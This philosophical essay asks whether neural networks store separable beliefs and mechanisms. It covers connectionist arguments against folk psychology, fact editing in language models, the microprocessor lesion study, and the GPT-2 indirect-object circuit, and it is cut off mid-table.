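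Ramsey and colleagues' first network, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 connection weights and five biases, which are constants that the hidden and output units add to their weighted sums. They trained it on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". They coded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. They adjusted the weights by back-propagation, a standard training method, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified two new sentences correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

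Many older models of memory stored each proposition in a separate node, so a researcher could delete one without disturbing the rest. In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each weight affects the answers to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer.

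They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. Either network could model a person who believes that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues thought the networks shared no connectionist feature that would make such believers a natural class.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same 16 sentences would probably differ in many places too. A more informative test is to start with Network A and look for the smallest change that adds the new sentence. We can work out that change from the codes, five of which are below.

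| Sentence | Animal code | Property code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | False |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | False |
| Fish have eggs (added) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

The first two property units are off in all 16 original sentences and on in "Fish have eggs". Someone could therefore add the new sentence to Network A by changing only the eight weights from those two units to the hidden units. Choosing the right values would make the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have fins", which the network already classifies as true. Its responses to the other 16 sentences would not change, and restoring the eight original weights would delete the new sentence.

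The original sentences are harder to separate. The code for "Dogs have fur" equals the code for "Dogs have fins" plus the code for "Dogs have paws" minus the code for "Dogs have scales". So no change to the weights or biases of the hidden units can alter their response to "Dogs have fur" without also altering their response to at least one of the other three. A change might still reverse the answer about fur while shifting the others too little to matter. The overlap, however, comes from the codes the researchers chose, not from training. The example shows that a network of this kind can store propositions in a way that makes them hard to separate, but not that it must.

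### From shared weights to missing causes

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. The network has no discrete piece that represents any one proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network does.
3. Folk psychology says that particular beliefs do play causal roles in particular inferences and actions.

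Therefore, if the best models of human memory are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

Egan objects that the second step follows from the first only if a representation has to be a discrete piece of the network to cause anything, an assumption Ramsey and colleagues don't argue for. Representations could be discrete causes even if they share weights. Two radio stations, for example, send their signals through the same air, but an engineer can jam one and leave the other playing. Egan also mentions a very simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, that spreads each representation over many units but still lets a researcher add or delete representations one at a time.

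Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this. They conceded that somebody might find a hidden code that kept the propositions distinct, and that this would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critic had to show that such a code was likely. That was reasonable in 1990. It is harder to defend now that superposition is a definite account of how such a code could work, and functions that share neurons can sometimes be separated.

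Some critics suggested looking for a network's beliefs in the activations of its hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages), and this pattern could be the network's belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, whereas this pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you seldom think about it. A person also has many beliefs at once, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

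The critics then proposed that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern, just as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last, but denied that they are discrete. The same weights produce all the patterns, so we can't say that one disposition contributed to an inference and another didn't, as we can with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

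This is a better argument than the one about causes in general, but Network A is a poor test of it. The network takes in one sentence and outputs one verdict. It never infers one thing from another, so however it stored its beliefs, nothing in it could correspond to Clouseau's using one belief and ignoring another. A language model given a text about the butler, the hotel and the train has to combine several facts to reach a conclusion. It too has only one overall pattern of activation at each moment, but that pattern can carry many features at once, and a researcher can try changing one to see whether the conclusion changes.

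### Beliefs without matching parts

Other philosophers denied that beliefs need matching parts in the brain. Donald Davidson described an interpreter who has to work out a person's beliefs, her desires and what her words mean all together, from her behaviour alone. He argued that the interpreter can't begin without assuming that most of the person's beliefs are true and consistent. Dennett's "intentional stance" is a successor to this programme. On such views, a person believes something if the best overall interpretation of what she does includes that belief, so finding that her brain doesn't store beliefs separately wouldn't show that she lacks them.

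An interpretationist could still agree that Network A has no beliefs. It can only answer yes or no to short coded sentences, and Davidson thought that a belief must be part of a largely coherent system of beliefs. On this view, Network A lacks beliefs because it does so little, not because of how it stores information.

Interpretationists have more trouble explaining how one belief or desire can be active while another is idle. Ramsey and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and that she can do both at her office. She goes to talk to the assistant, but without that desire she would still have gone, to send the e-mail. Similarly, removing one of two network parts that back each other up may barely lower the network's score. An interpreter who saw only Alice's movements might therefore never find out why she went. He could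 deny that there is any fact about which desire moved her, but then he would have to give up the common belief that a person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them.

Egan has a similar complaint. In "she quit smoking because she believed it was harming her health", the word "because" seems to mean what it does in "the fire started because the wiring was overloaded". Egan also imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person while Martians work its limbs and voice by remote control. We could easily predict its behaviour from beliefs and desires, but they wouldn't be its own. So whether something has beliefs must depend to some extent on what happens inside it.

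She herself holds that folk psychology treats beliefs as inner causes but doesn't specify how they are built. She points out that children can explain people's behaviour by beliefs and desires at six or seven, yet show no sign of having views on whether causes must be discrete structures. Adults also agree closely about who believes what, even though they disagree or know nothing about what beliefs are made of.

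No finite brain or computer could have a separate part for every belief anyway. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who believes a proposition p arguably also believes, in a dispositional sense, "p or q" for every other proposition q. Egan says that models that store beliefs as sentences have the same problem, and that their defenders also treat most lasting beliefs as dispositions.

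Egan's reply seems to me the best of these, if "me" is any reader who wants to keep both beliefs and brain science.

Separability still matters, because Egan accepts that people gain and lose beliefs more or less one at a time, though she adds that beliefs come in small clusters. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that nobody can ring him. But a network in which changing any one belief disturbed hundreds of unrelated ones would be a poor model of Henry.

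### Standing beliefs and active judgements

Chalmers applies these ideas to AI systems by calling for "propositional interpretability", which means explaining what a system does by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. Finding which concepts are active inside a model is not enough, because the concepts for killing and for humans would be active both in a model that represented "Kill humans" and in one that represented "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, since a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes.

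He distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as your belief while asleep that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent attitudes, such as a judgement you are making now. In a network, dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. This partly answers the objection that activations are too fleeting to be beliefs, because occurrent judgements are supposed to be fleeting. It also suggests how to ask Clouseau's question about a network. A researcher can look for the judgement about the train in the activations while the network is drawing its conclusion, even if she can't find any weights that store only that fact.

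Chalmers's best example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When researchers altered the activations so that a black tile on one square read as white, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. Changing one judgement about the board therefore had the right effect on behaviour, which is roughly what propositional modularity requires of active judgements. But few topics that people discuss with a language model are as well defined as an Othello board, which has a fixed set of squares whose contents the researchers knew.

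A network may also have no separate part for each proposition because it builds propositions from reusable pieces. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to identify which name went with which country. Together the probes could decode that Greg lives in Italy. The model can therefore represent that proposition without a part reserved for it.

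### What would count as a belief in a language model

Reading a proposition from activations doesn't establish that the model believes it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer |
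| Coherence | It is roughly consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings of sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output |

Accuracy alone is too weak. Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but Herrmann and Levinstein report that its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences. The probe had probably found some other property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

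Some evidence counts against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations can differ even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this weak evidence, partly because better methods may find a more uniform representation. If uniformity failed, they would conclude only that the model has no single belief-like representation, not that it has no beliefs in any sense.

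None of the four criteria requires the model to store each belief separately. Uniformity even requires the model to share one way of marking truth and falsehood across all sentences. A model could meet all four criteria while its weights stored every fact mixed together with the others, so the criteria don't support the demand that Ramsey and colleagues made of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief need no inner representation. They look inside models because they think a model's behaviour gives an interpreter too little evidence. That reason is weaker for models that carry out long tasks with tools than for the ones they had in mind, which mostly continued text.

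### Editing a single fact

If a language model stored its facts separately, researchers should be able to find one and change it. They often look for a fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces that probability to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time, and infer that the fact is stored in the layers that make "Seattle" likely again when restored.

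Researchers can change a fact with an editing method called ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one weight matrix in one MLP block. If the matrix is W, the edited matrix is W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For an input x, the block's output changes by u multiplied by the overlap between v and x, so the output stays the same if they don't overlap. Adding "Fish have eggs" to Network A through its two unused units would also be a rank-one change, and the new sentence's special units would not overlap with the old sentences. In a language model, the inputs for different facts usually overlap, so editing one fact can affect others.

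Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, got right. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

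The results are weaker evidence against localisation than they first appear. Edits achieved more than 96% of the largest possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. Tracing also measures where activations carry a fact during a single run, while ROME changes weights, so tracing may be examining an active judgement and ROME a standing belief. Because every layer writes into the same stream, a strong enough signal from one layer can also override a fact stored in another. The experiment does show that successfully editing a fact at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there, although many earlier studies had used edits as evidence of this kind.

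Hase and colleagues describe a test of whether an edit changes only one fact. Researchers change the country the model gives for Paris, then check that it still puts Marseille in France. But some related answers should change. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should tell a tourist who wants to see it to fly to Rome, and Chalmers reports that edited models do. He also reports that they don't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed how the model continues certain phrases about the tower without changing the converse fact.

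The robustness tests that Chalmers cited in 2025 date from 2022, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models in use in 2026. They do show that a good test must measure two kinds of failure. An edit can damage unrelated facts, as when changing the model's location for Paris also changes its location for Marseille, or it can leave unchanged the facts that follow from the new one. A researcher who counts only the first kind of failure will give the best scores to edits that leave the model contradicting itself. Methods that edit components of the weights, instead of a matrix chosen in advance, need testing for both.

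## A microprocessor studied by breaking its parts

Researchers who ablate or edit a network infer what a part does from what changes when they interfere with it. This method is hard to check on a language model because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried it on a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. They applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the chip to see whether they would uncover what electrical engineering students learn about it. The methods revealed plenty of structure but did not come close to explaining how the chip works.

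### The chip and the lesions

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari VCS games console. An earlier team had stripped several chips with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. Their wiring diagram was good enough for researchers to simulate the voltage on every wire.

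Engineers divide the chip into parts at several levels. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off. Each register stores one byte. An arithmetic unit adds and subtracts using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the experiment covered only the first seconds of each game. For each transistor in turn, they held its input high, which left it stuck on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

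| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| No game failed | 1,565 |

About 44% of the transistors were necessary for every game, and about 5% were necessary for only one. The published transistor counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but this doesn't affect the argument.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

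A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that she had found cells dedicated to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call the equivalent conclusion about the chip "grossly misleading". No part of the chip is dedicated to any game. Each game is a program stored in memory, and the chip carries out its instructions one at a time, as it would for any other program.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" doesn't trace why particular lesions stopped only one game, but this could happen if, for example, Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracts one number from another before drawing its first frame. Damaging a transistor used only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two working. But the transistor's function would be to help subtract, so a fourth game that subtracted that early would fail as well.

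The number of transistors that look specific to Donkey Kong therefore depends on which other games the experimenters try. If they had left out Pitfall, the transistors that only Donkey Kong and Pitfall need would also have looked specific to Donkey Kong. Trying a hundred games might have left almost no transistors that looked specific to it.

Neuropsychologists often look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A but spares B, while damage to another part does the reverse. One lesion that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would meet that definition. The games would be separable in the limited sense that someone could disable either without stopping the other, but neither would have a mechanism of its own. Similarly, a researcher who removes a language model's ability to do arithmetic without impairing its French may have found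 a part that does arithmetic, or she may have found a general-purpose part that the model didn't need for the French sentences she tested.

### What single lesions miss

Lesions can also hide parts that do exist. The decoder and the arithmetic unit have different jobs, but damage to either could stop all three games. A researcher who had only the counts would put both in the same group of 1,560 transistors and could not tell them apart.

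The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect aren't necessarily idle either. Some may do work that none of the games uses in its first seconds. Others may affect something after the first frame. A transistor that is normally on during start-up would behave no differently if stuck on. Some may also back each other up, and a thorough search for those would require damaging transistors in pairs, and there are 6,158,295 pairs.

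Jonas and Kording tried several other methods from neuroscience, and some of these went wrong in similar ways.

| Method | What they found | What they already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves: does a transistor's switching rate depend on the brightness of the last pixel? | For a few transistors it did, strongly | None of the five they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness |
| Granger causality: does one region's past activity help predict another's? | In Pitfall, the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic) seemed not to affect the other registers | It does affect them |
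| Dimensionality reduction: can a few shared patterns summarise all the activity? | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | The signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The tuning curves are the closest of these to the probes interpretability researchers use. A researcher might be able to infer a pixel's brightness from transistors that play no direct part in setting it.

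The chip is about as modular as a machine can be, so these failures are evidence against the methods, not against separable mechanisms. A neural network may therefore have well-defined parts even when lesioning it gives confusing results. Tidy results are no better evidence that it has them, since the results for the single-game transistors were also tidy but misleading.

Jonas and Kording think better experiments would have helped. If they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation at every step, they would have learned much more from damaging transistors. They could also have looked for adders if they had known that chips contain them. Interpretability researchers have control similar to that in the first experiment, because they can choose every word of a model's input, but they rarely know in advance what the equivalent of an adder would be.

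Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains. Language models differ from the chip too. The games were stored outside the chip, so damaging transistors could not have revealed parts specific to one game. A model's knowledge of French is in its weights, so a part that serves only French could exist. But a prompt works a little like a program, because it determines which of the model's general abilities are used. Two tasks may therefore differ only in how they use the same parts.

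### Why scientists assume that systems come apart

In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson (1993) explain why scientists rely on such methods even though they often fail. They describe decomposition and localisation as heuristics, shortcuts that make a search manageable by assuming something about the answer. Decomposition assumes that a few functions, which interact very little, together produce the behaviour. Localisation matches each function to a part that performs it, though the part may be spread out in space. A heuristic tends to fail wherever its assumption is false, so its failures are systematic.

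They borrow an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how much work the assumption saves. Suppose ten genes each come in two variants. If organisms inherit the genes independently, a biologist can describe the population with ten numbers, one for each gene. If the genes are linked, she needs the frequency of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,023 numbers because the frequencies sum to one. The same arithmetic applies to ablating ten components of a neural network. Ten experiments are enough if the effects add up, but a researcher may need as many as 1,023 if every combination can have its own effect.

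Scientists usually start by assuming that a system's parts interact little, and find out later how much they do interact. Bechtel and Richardson think that scientists often learn more from failed decompositions than from successful ones, because the failures lead them to influences that the simple model left out.

They are especially wary of lesions. They cite the psychologist R. L. Gregory, who pointed out that removing a resistor may make a radio hum, but it would be silly to call the resistor a hum-suppressor. They recommend interfering with the system in several ways, by stimulating parts as well as damaging them, and then explaining how the parts work together when the system is intact. The Donkey Kong transistors would fail that last requirement, because nobody could explain how they work together to produce the game.

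Bechtel and Richardson also distinguish component systems from integrated systems. In a component system, each part behaves mainly according to its own make-up, so a scientist can study it in isolation. Such systems are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. In an integrated system, the organisation of the whole helps to determine what each part does, for example through feedback, so studying a part in isolation may be misleading.

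The chip is a component system, but it is less clear whether a neural network is one. A neuron, unlike an adder, need not do a recognisable part of the task, and the network's behaviour may depend on how thousands of neurons connect. A later chapter of the book discusses "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, and the chapter's introduction is titled "Dispensing with Modules".

### Systems that may be too integrated

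Silberstein and Chemero think that many living systems violate the assumptions behind these heuristics, and don't just make them hard to apply. In a solo follow-up to their 2013 paper, Silberstein argues that the violations come from "contextuality and global constraints", which he finds in most complex biological systems. Roughly, a part is contextual if what it does depends on what happens elsewhere, and a constraint is global if it comes from the organisation of the whole system rather than from any one part.

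The argument goes something like this:

1. A mechanistic explanation divides a system's behaviour into functions and assigns each one to a part.
2. In some systems, what a part does depends so heavily on the rest that it has no function of its own.

Therefore those systems have no mechanistic explanation, unless philosophers stretch the term.

This problem is deeper than Jonas and Kording's. Better experiments would have revealed the chip's adders, but if a part has no function, no experiment can find one.

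Whether the second premise is true of brains is partly an empirical question. In *Motivations for the Kohler strategy*, Anderson accepts that explaining a brain by its components would suit one that was decomposable or nearly so, but he doubts that ours is. He regards it as a massive network of overlapping hierarchies that influence each other in every direction, and wants a more flexible way of explaining it.

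### Changing one part and leaving the others alone

The phrase "a function of its own" is vague. James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, proposed a condition that makes it more exact. It should be possible, at least in principle, to change how one part of a mechanism works without changing how the others work.

The condition concerns the rules that the parts follow, not their outputs. Suppose part B doubles whatever it receives from A, and part C subtracts 1 from whatever it receives from B. When A sends 2, B sends 4 and C gives 3. Jamming A so that it always sends 5 makes B send 10 and C give 9. Both outputs change, but B still doubles and C still subtracts 1, so the condition holds. It would fail if jamming A made B triple its input instead.

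Philosophers disagree about whether every mechanism has to meet this condition. One argument for it is that a claim about what a part does is of little use to a repairer or an experimenter unless she knows what will stay the same when she changes that part. One argument against it is that carburettors and embryos seem not to meet it, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no mechanisms. In Nancy Cartwright's example, the shape of one chamber in a carburettor fixes several of the relations between air and fuel, so an engineer can't alter one relation and leave the rest. Sandra Mitchell pointed to experiments in which biologists disable a gene and the rest of the genetic network reorganises, so the organism may develop almost normally.

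A trained neural network trivially meets the condition at the level of single neurons. Its weights stay fixed during an ablation, so every remaining neuron still computes the same function of its inputs. The chip's transistors meet it too, unlike many brain cells, which can change their connections after an injury. But a list of every neuron's weighted sum would not be a satisfying explanation. Researchers want to say that one attention head copies names or that another detects repetition, and at that level the condition can fail.

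Self-repair shows how this can happen. Suppose component B adds whatever is needed to bring component A's output up to 3. Normally A outputs 3 and B outputs 0, so a researcher labels B "inactive". When she ablates A, B outputs 3. B still follows the same rule, 3 minus A, but the label no longer fits because it summarised B's behaviour over too narrow a range of conditions.

Whether a network meets Woodward's condition therefore depends on how a researcher describes its parts and how widely she expects the description to hold. The condition is a good test of a proposed decomposition, though a poor test of whether a network has mechanisms at all. Someone who claims that a head copies names, for example, can change something else in the network and check whether the head still copies them.

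### Two replies on behalf of mechanisms

Defenders of mechanisms can reply to Silberstein and Chemero that integrated systems still have organised parts. Early in the twentieth century, biochemists described the cell's metabolism as a chain of reactions in which each step feeds the next. Then they discovered that coenzymes help match how fast a cell breaks down food to the work the cell is doing. Bechtel and Richardson say that this discovery made the simple chain look extremely oversimplified. Biochemists still explained metabolism by its parts, but they added feedback to their account of the enzymes.

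*The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001) defends a similar view in general terms. It argues that decomposing a complex system and localising its components is compatible with stressing its complexity. It also argues that this work provides the foundation for dynamical analysis, which describes how the system changes over time, because the equations must refer to the system's parts.

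I find this reply convincing as a defence of mechanistic explanation, but it is a much weaker defence of studying a network's parts in isolation. A biochemist who put one enzyme in a test tube would learn which reaction it speeds up, but not how fast that reaction runs in a living cell.

The other reply is that a system may have separable parts at one scale but not at another. Registers and adders are good units for explaining the chip's computation, even though single transistors are poor units for explaining games. Jonas and Kording accept that damaging something larger, such as the console's entire graphics chip, might roughly separate some functions. They add that knowing where a function is, at any scale, is only the very beginning of understanding it.

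This reply is correct but too easy to make, because there is always another scale to try. At the largest scale, the whole network is a single part, with no other parts to interact with. The reply is useful only with a proposed scale and a measurement showing that the parts at that scale interact weakly. For a neural network, the parts could be groups of attention heads or directions in its activations.

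### Are deep networks mechanisms?

Some philosophers have defended the mechanistic approach to neural networks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) considers the objection that mechanistic explanations of these networks are incomplete. Strict mechanists want an explanation to specify all the relevant parts and operations, including their physical structure. But a deep network is usually a mathematical object that ordinary chips simulate by multiplying matrices, so its "neurons" aren't physical things.

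Rabiza gives two answers. First, a description of a network's functions can count as a sketch of a mechanism. It omits the hardware by design, but it still limits what the hardware can be like, because only some physical systems can carry out the computation. Second, computing systems are mechanisms because of what they are for. Philosophers already explain Turing machines, which are purely mathematical, by the functions of their tape and processing device, and Rabiza thinks they can treat deep networks the same way.

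These answers are reasonable, but they address a different objection from Silberstein and Chemero's. A network could be a mathematical mechanism and still be so integrated that nobody could say what any part contributes. The appeal to purpose doesn't help either, because developers can train a network for a purpose without each part having a purpose of its own.

Rabiza also relies on Woodward's account of causation to argue that we can use mechanistic explanations to work out what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, X causes Y if an intervention on X changes Y. This requirement is weaker than Woodward's condition on the parts of mechanisms. The Donkey Kong transistors meet the weaker requirement, since jamming one of them stops the game. Interventions can therefore establish that a part makes a difference without establishing what its function is.

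Later in the chapter, Rabiza concedes that complex networks "may resemble *non-decomposable systems*" and that explanations by parts may work only for subsystems or toy models. Where such explanations fail, Rabiza recommends ones that draw on the overall pattern of connections. This concession seems to me more important than the defence, because it leaves open the question that divides the two sides.

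In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook start from the idea that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as biologists study an organism. They think its working parts may be circuits, or directions in the network's activations, that emerge only in training, and they don't expect them to be neurons or layers. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects mechanisms because single neurons are hard to interpret.

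They also answer the worry that large models are too complex to explain. Researchers don't have to examine billions of parameters one by one, because patterns recur and a fairly abstract description is often enough. But integration is a separate problem from complexity, because how easily a system can be decomposed depends on how strongly its parts affect each other. Even a system of ten parts may be hard to decompose if they all affect each other strongly.

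Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about understanding AI systems than brains, partly because researchers can perform any experiment they like on a network and observe all its effects. Jonas and Kording's study of a chip suggests that such access may not be enough. They had complete access to every transistor and wire, but still found transistors that appeared to be specific to the game Donkey Kong. They lacked a way to isolate one operation and some idea of what to look for.

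Kästner and Crook's best evidence comes from a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back through the earlier layers to the image. When they tested these neurons on artificial images, the neurons responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. They then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and its responses to the same images closely matched those of the original.

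The rebuilt circuit is much stronger evidence than a lesion. A lesion shows at most that a part is necessary, and nobody could build Donkey Kong from a list of the transistors it needs to run. The rebuilt circuit shows that the explanation contains enough to produce the behaviour.

Still, the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Rabiza puts InceptionV1 at five to six million, so the explanation covers roughly 1% of the network. Curves are also a favourable case because people already knew what a curve was, as an engineer knows what an adder is. And a copy that works by itself doesn't show that the original is separable from the network around it. Later layers may use the curve detectors to recognise many kinds of object. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the detectors from InceptionV1 and see what else it could no longer recognise.

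## How GPT-2 small picks the right name, and how many circuits would do

The best-known circuit in a language model picks which of two people a sentence should mention next. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it through 26 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers came to treat it as the standard example of a successful decomposition, and its task became the most widely used test for methods that search for circuits. Other researchers have since found many different circuits in the same network that also get the name right, which bears directly on whether a network has only one correct division into parts.

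### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

The task is to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

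A person could solve the task in three steps: list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and say the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that the heads carry out roughly these steps. Each head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at earlier positions, and copies most from the positions that match best. Researchers say that the head attends to those positions. The circuit has seven classes of head:

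- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went".
- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction heads produce the same signal by another route. From the second "John" they attend to "went", which now carries the information about John.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to either "John".
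- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- Backup name mover heads normally do little for the answer, but they copy the name when someone knocks out the regular name movers.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the component they were studying. If the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank, the head had been helping the model favour the right name through that route. Three heads pushed the answer strongly towards the right name, so the researchers next used patching to find what controlled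 those three.

They also checked that the name movers copy names in general. They calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and found that name among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is better evidence of a function than Jonas and Kording had for any Donkey Kong transistor, because it predicts what the head would do with names outside the original prompt.

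Finally, they tested the whole circuit by knocking out every head output outside it. They replaced each of these outputs with its average over sentences that had the same grammar and three unrelated names, rather than with zero. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is. The circuit alone achieved most of the full model's performance on the task, though it makes up only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position in the text.

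Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit failed their hardest tests and that they left the MLP blocks running throughout. Knocking out any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those blocks together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore only the attention part of the mechanism, and the MLP part was still undescribed.

### When other parts make up the loss

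The backup name movers are an example of self-repair. If the regular name movers add 3 points to Mary's score (an invented figure) and the backups restore 2 of those points after an ablation, the score falls by only 1 point, and a researcher will credit the regular name movers with a third of what they contributed.

To get the right figure, she can measure what the name movers add directly to Mary's score in an undisturbed run, or ablate the backups too. Measuring the direct contribution misses anything a head does by influencing later heads, which is the only way the S-inhibition heads affect the score. Ablating the backups requires knowing which heads they are, and she may find them only after ablating the name movers.

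*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported self-repair outside this circuit, in how Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, recalls facts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token. If these layers lower the score less when an ablation has already reduced it, that would hide part of the ablation's effect too.

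This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout would be an obvious cause of spare components, and there is no settled explanation for why they appear without it. But McGrath and colleagues also found that ablating a layer typically affected only a few later layers, so the layers were fairly loosely coupled. That gives some support to near-decomposability, although the few layers that do respond may be the ones that matter most for the task.

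Ablation can also make neurons look more important than they are. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But the selected neurons probably didn't store facts about capitals, because the lead hardly changed when Yavuz gave them the values they took on other capital questions. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so later parts of the network seem to have relied on a constant input, which zeroing removed.

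### Testing every subset of 14 heads

Self-repair makes it risky to test heads one at a time. To avoid this problem, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, took the 14 heads in GPT-2 small with the largest individual effects and tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts, a total of 33.6 million interventions. They repeated this on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that other researchers had trained in the same way from different random seeds.

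Each pair consists of a base prompt and a donor prompt that differ only in which name they repeat. If John gives the drink in the base prompt, where the right answer is "Mary", then Mary gives it in the donor prompt, where the right answer is "John". He and colleagues ran the base prompt but replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last word with those from the donor run. The swap succeeded if "John" then scored higher than "Mary". They counted a set of heads as sufficient if swapping their outputs succeeded on more than 90% of the pairs.

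| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Best four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
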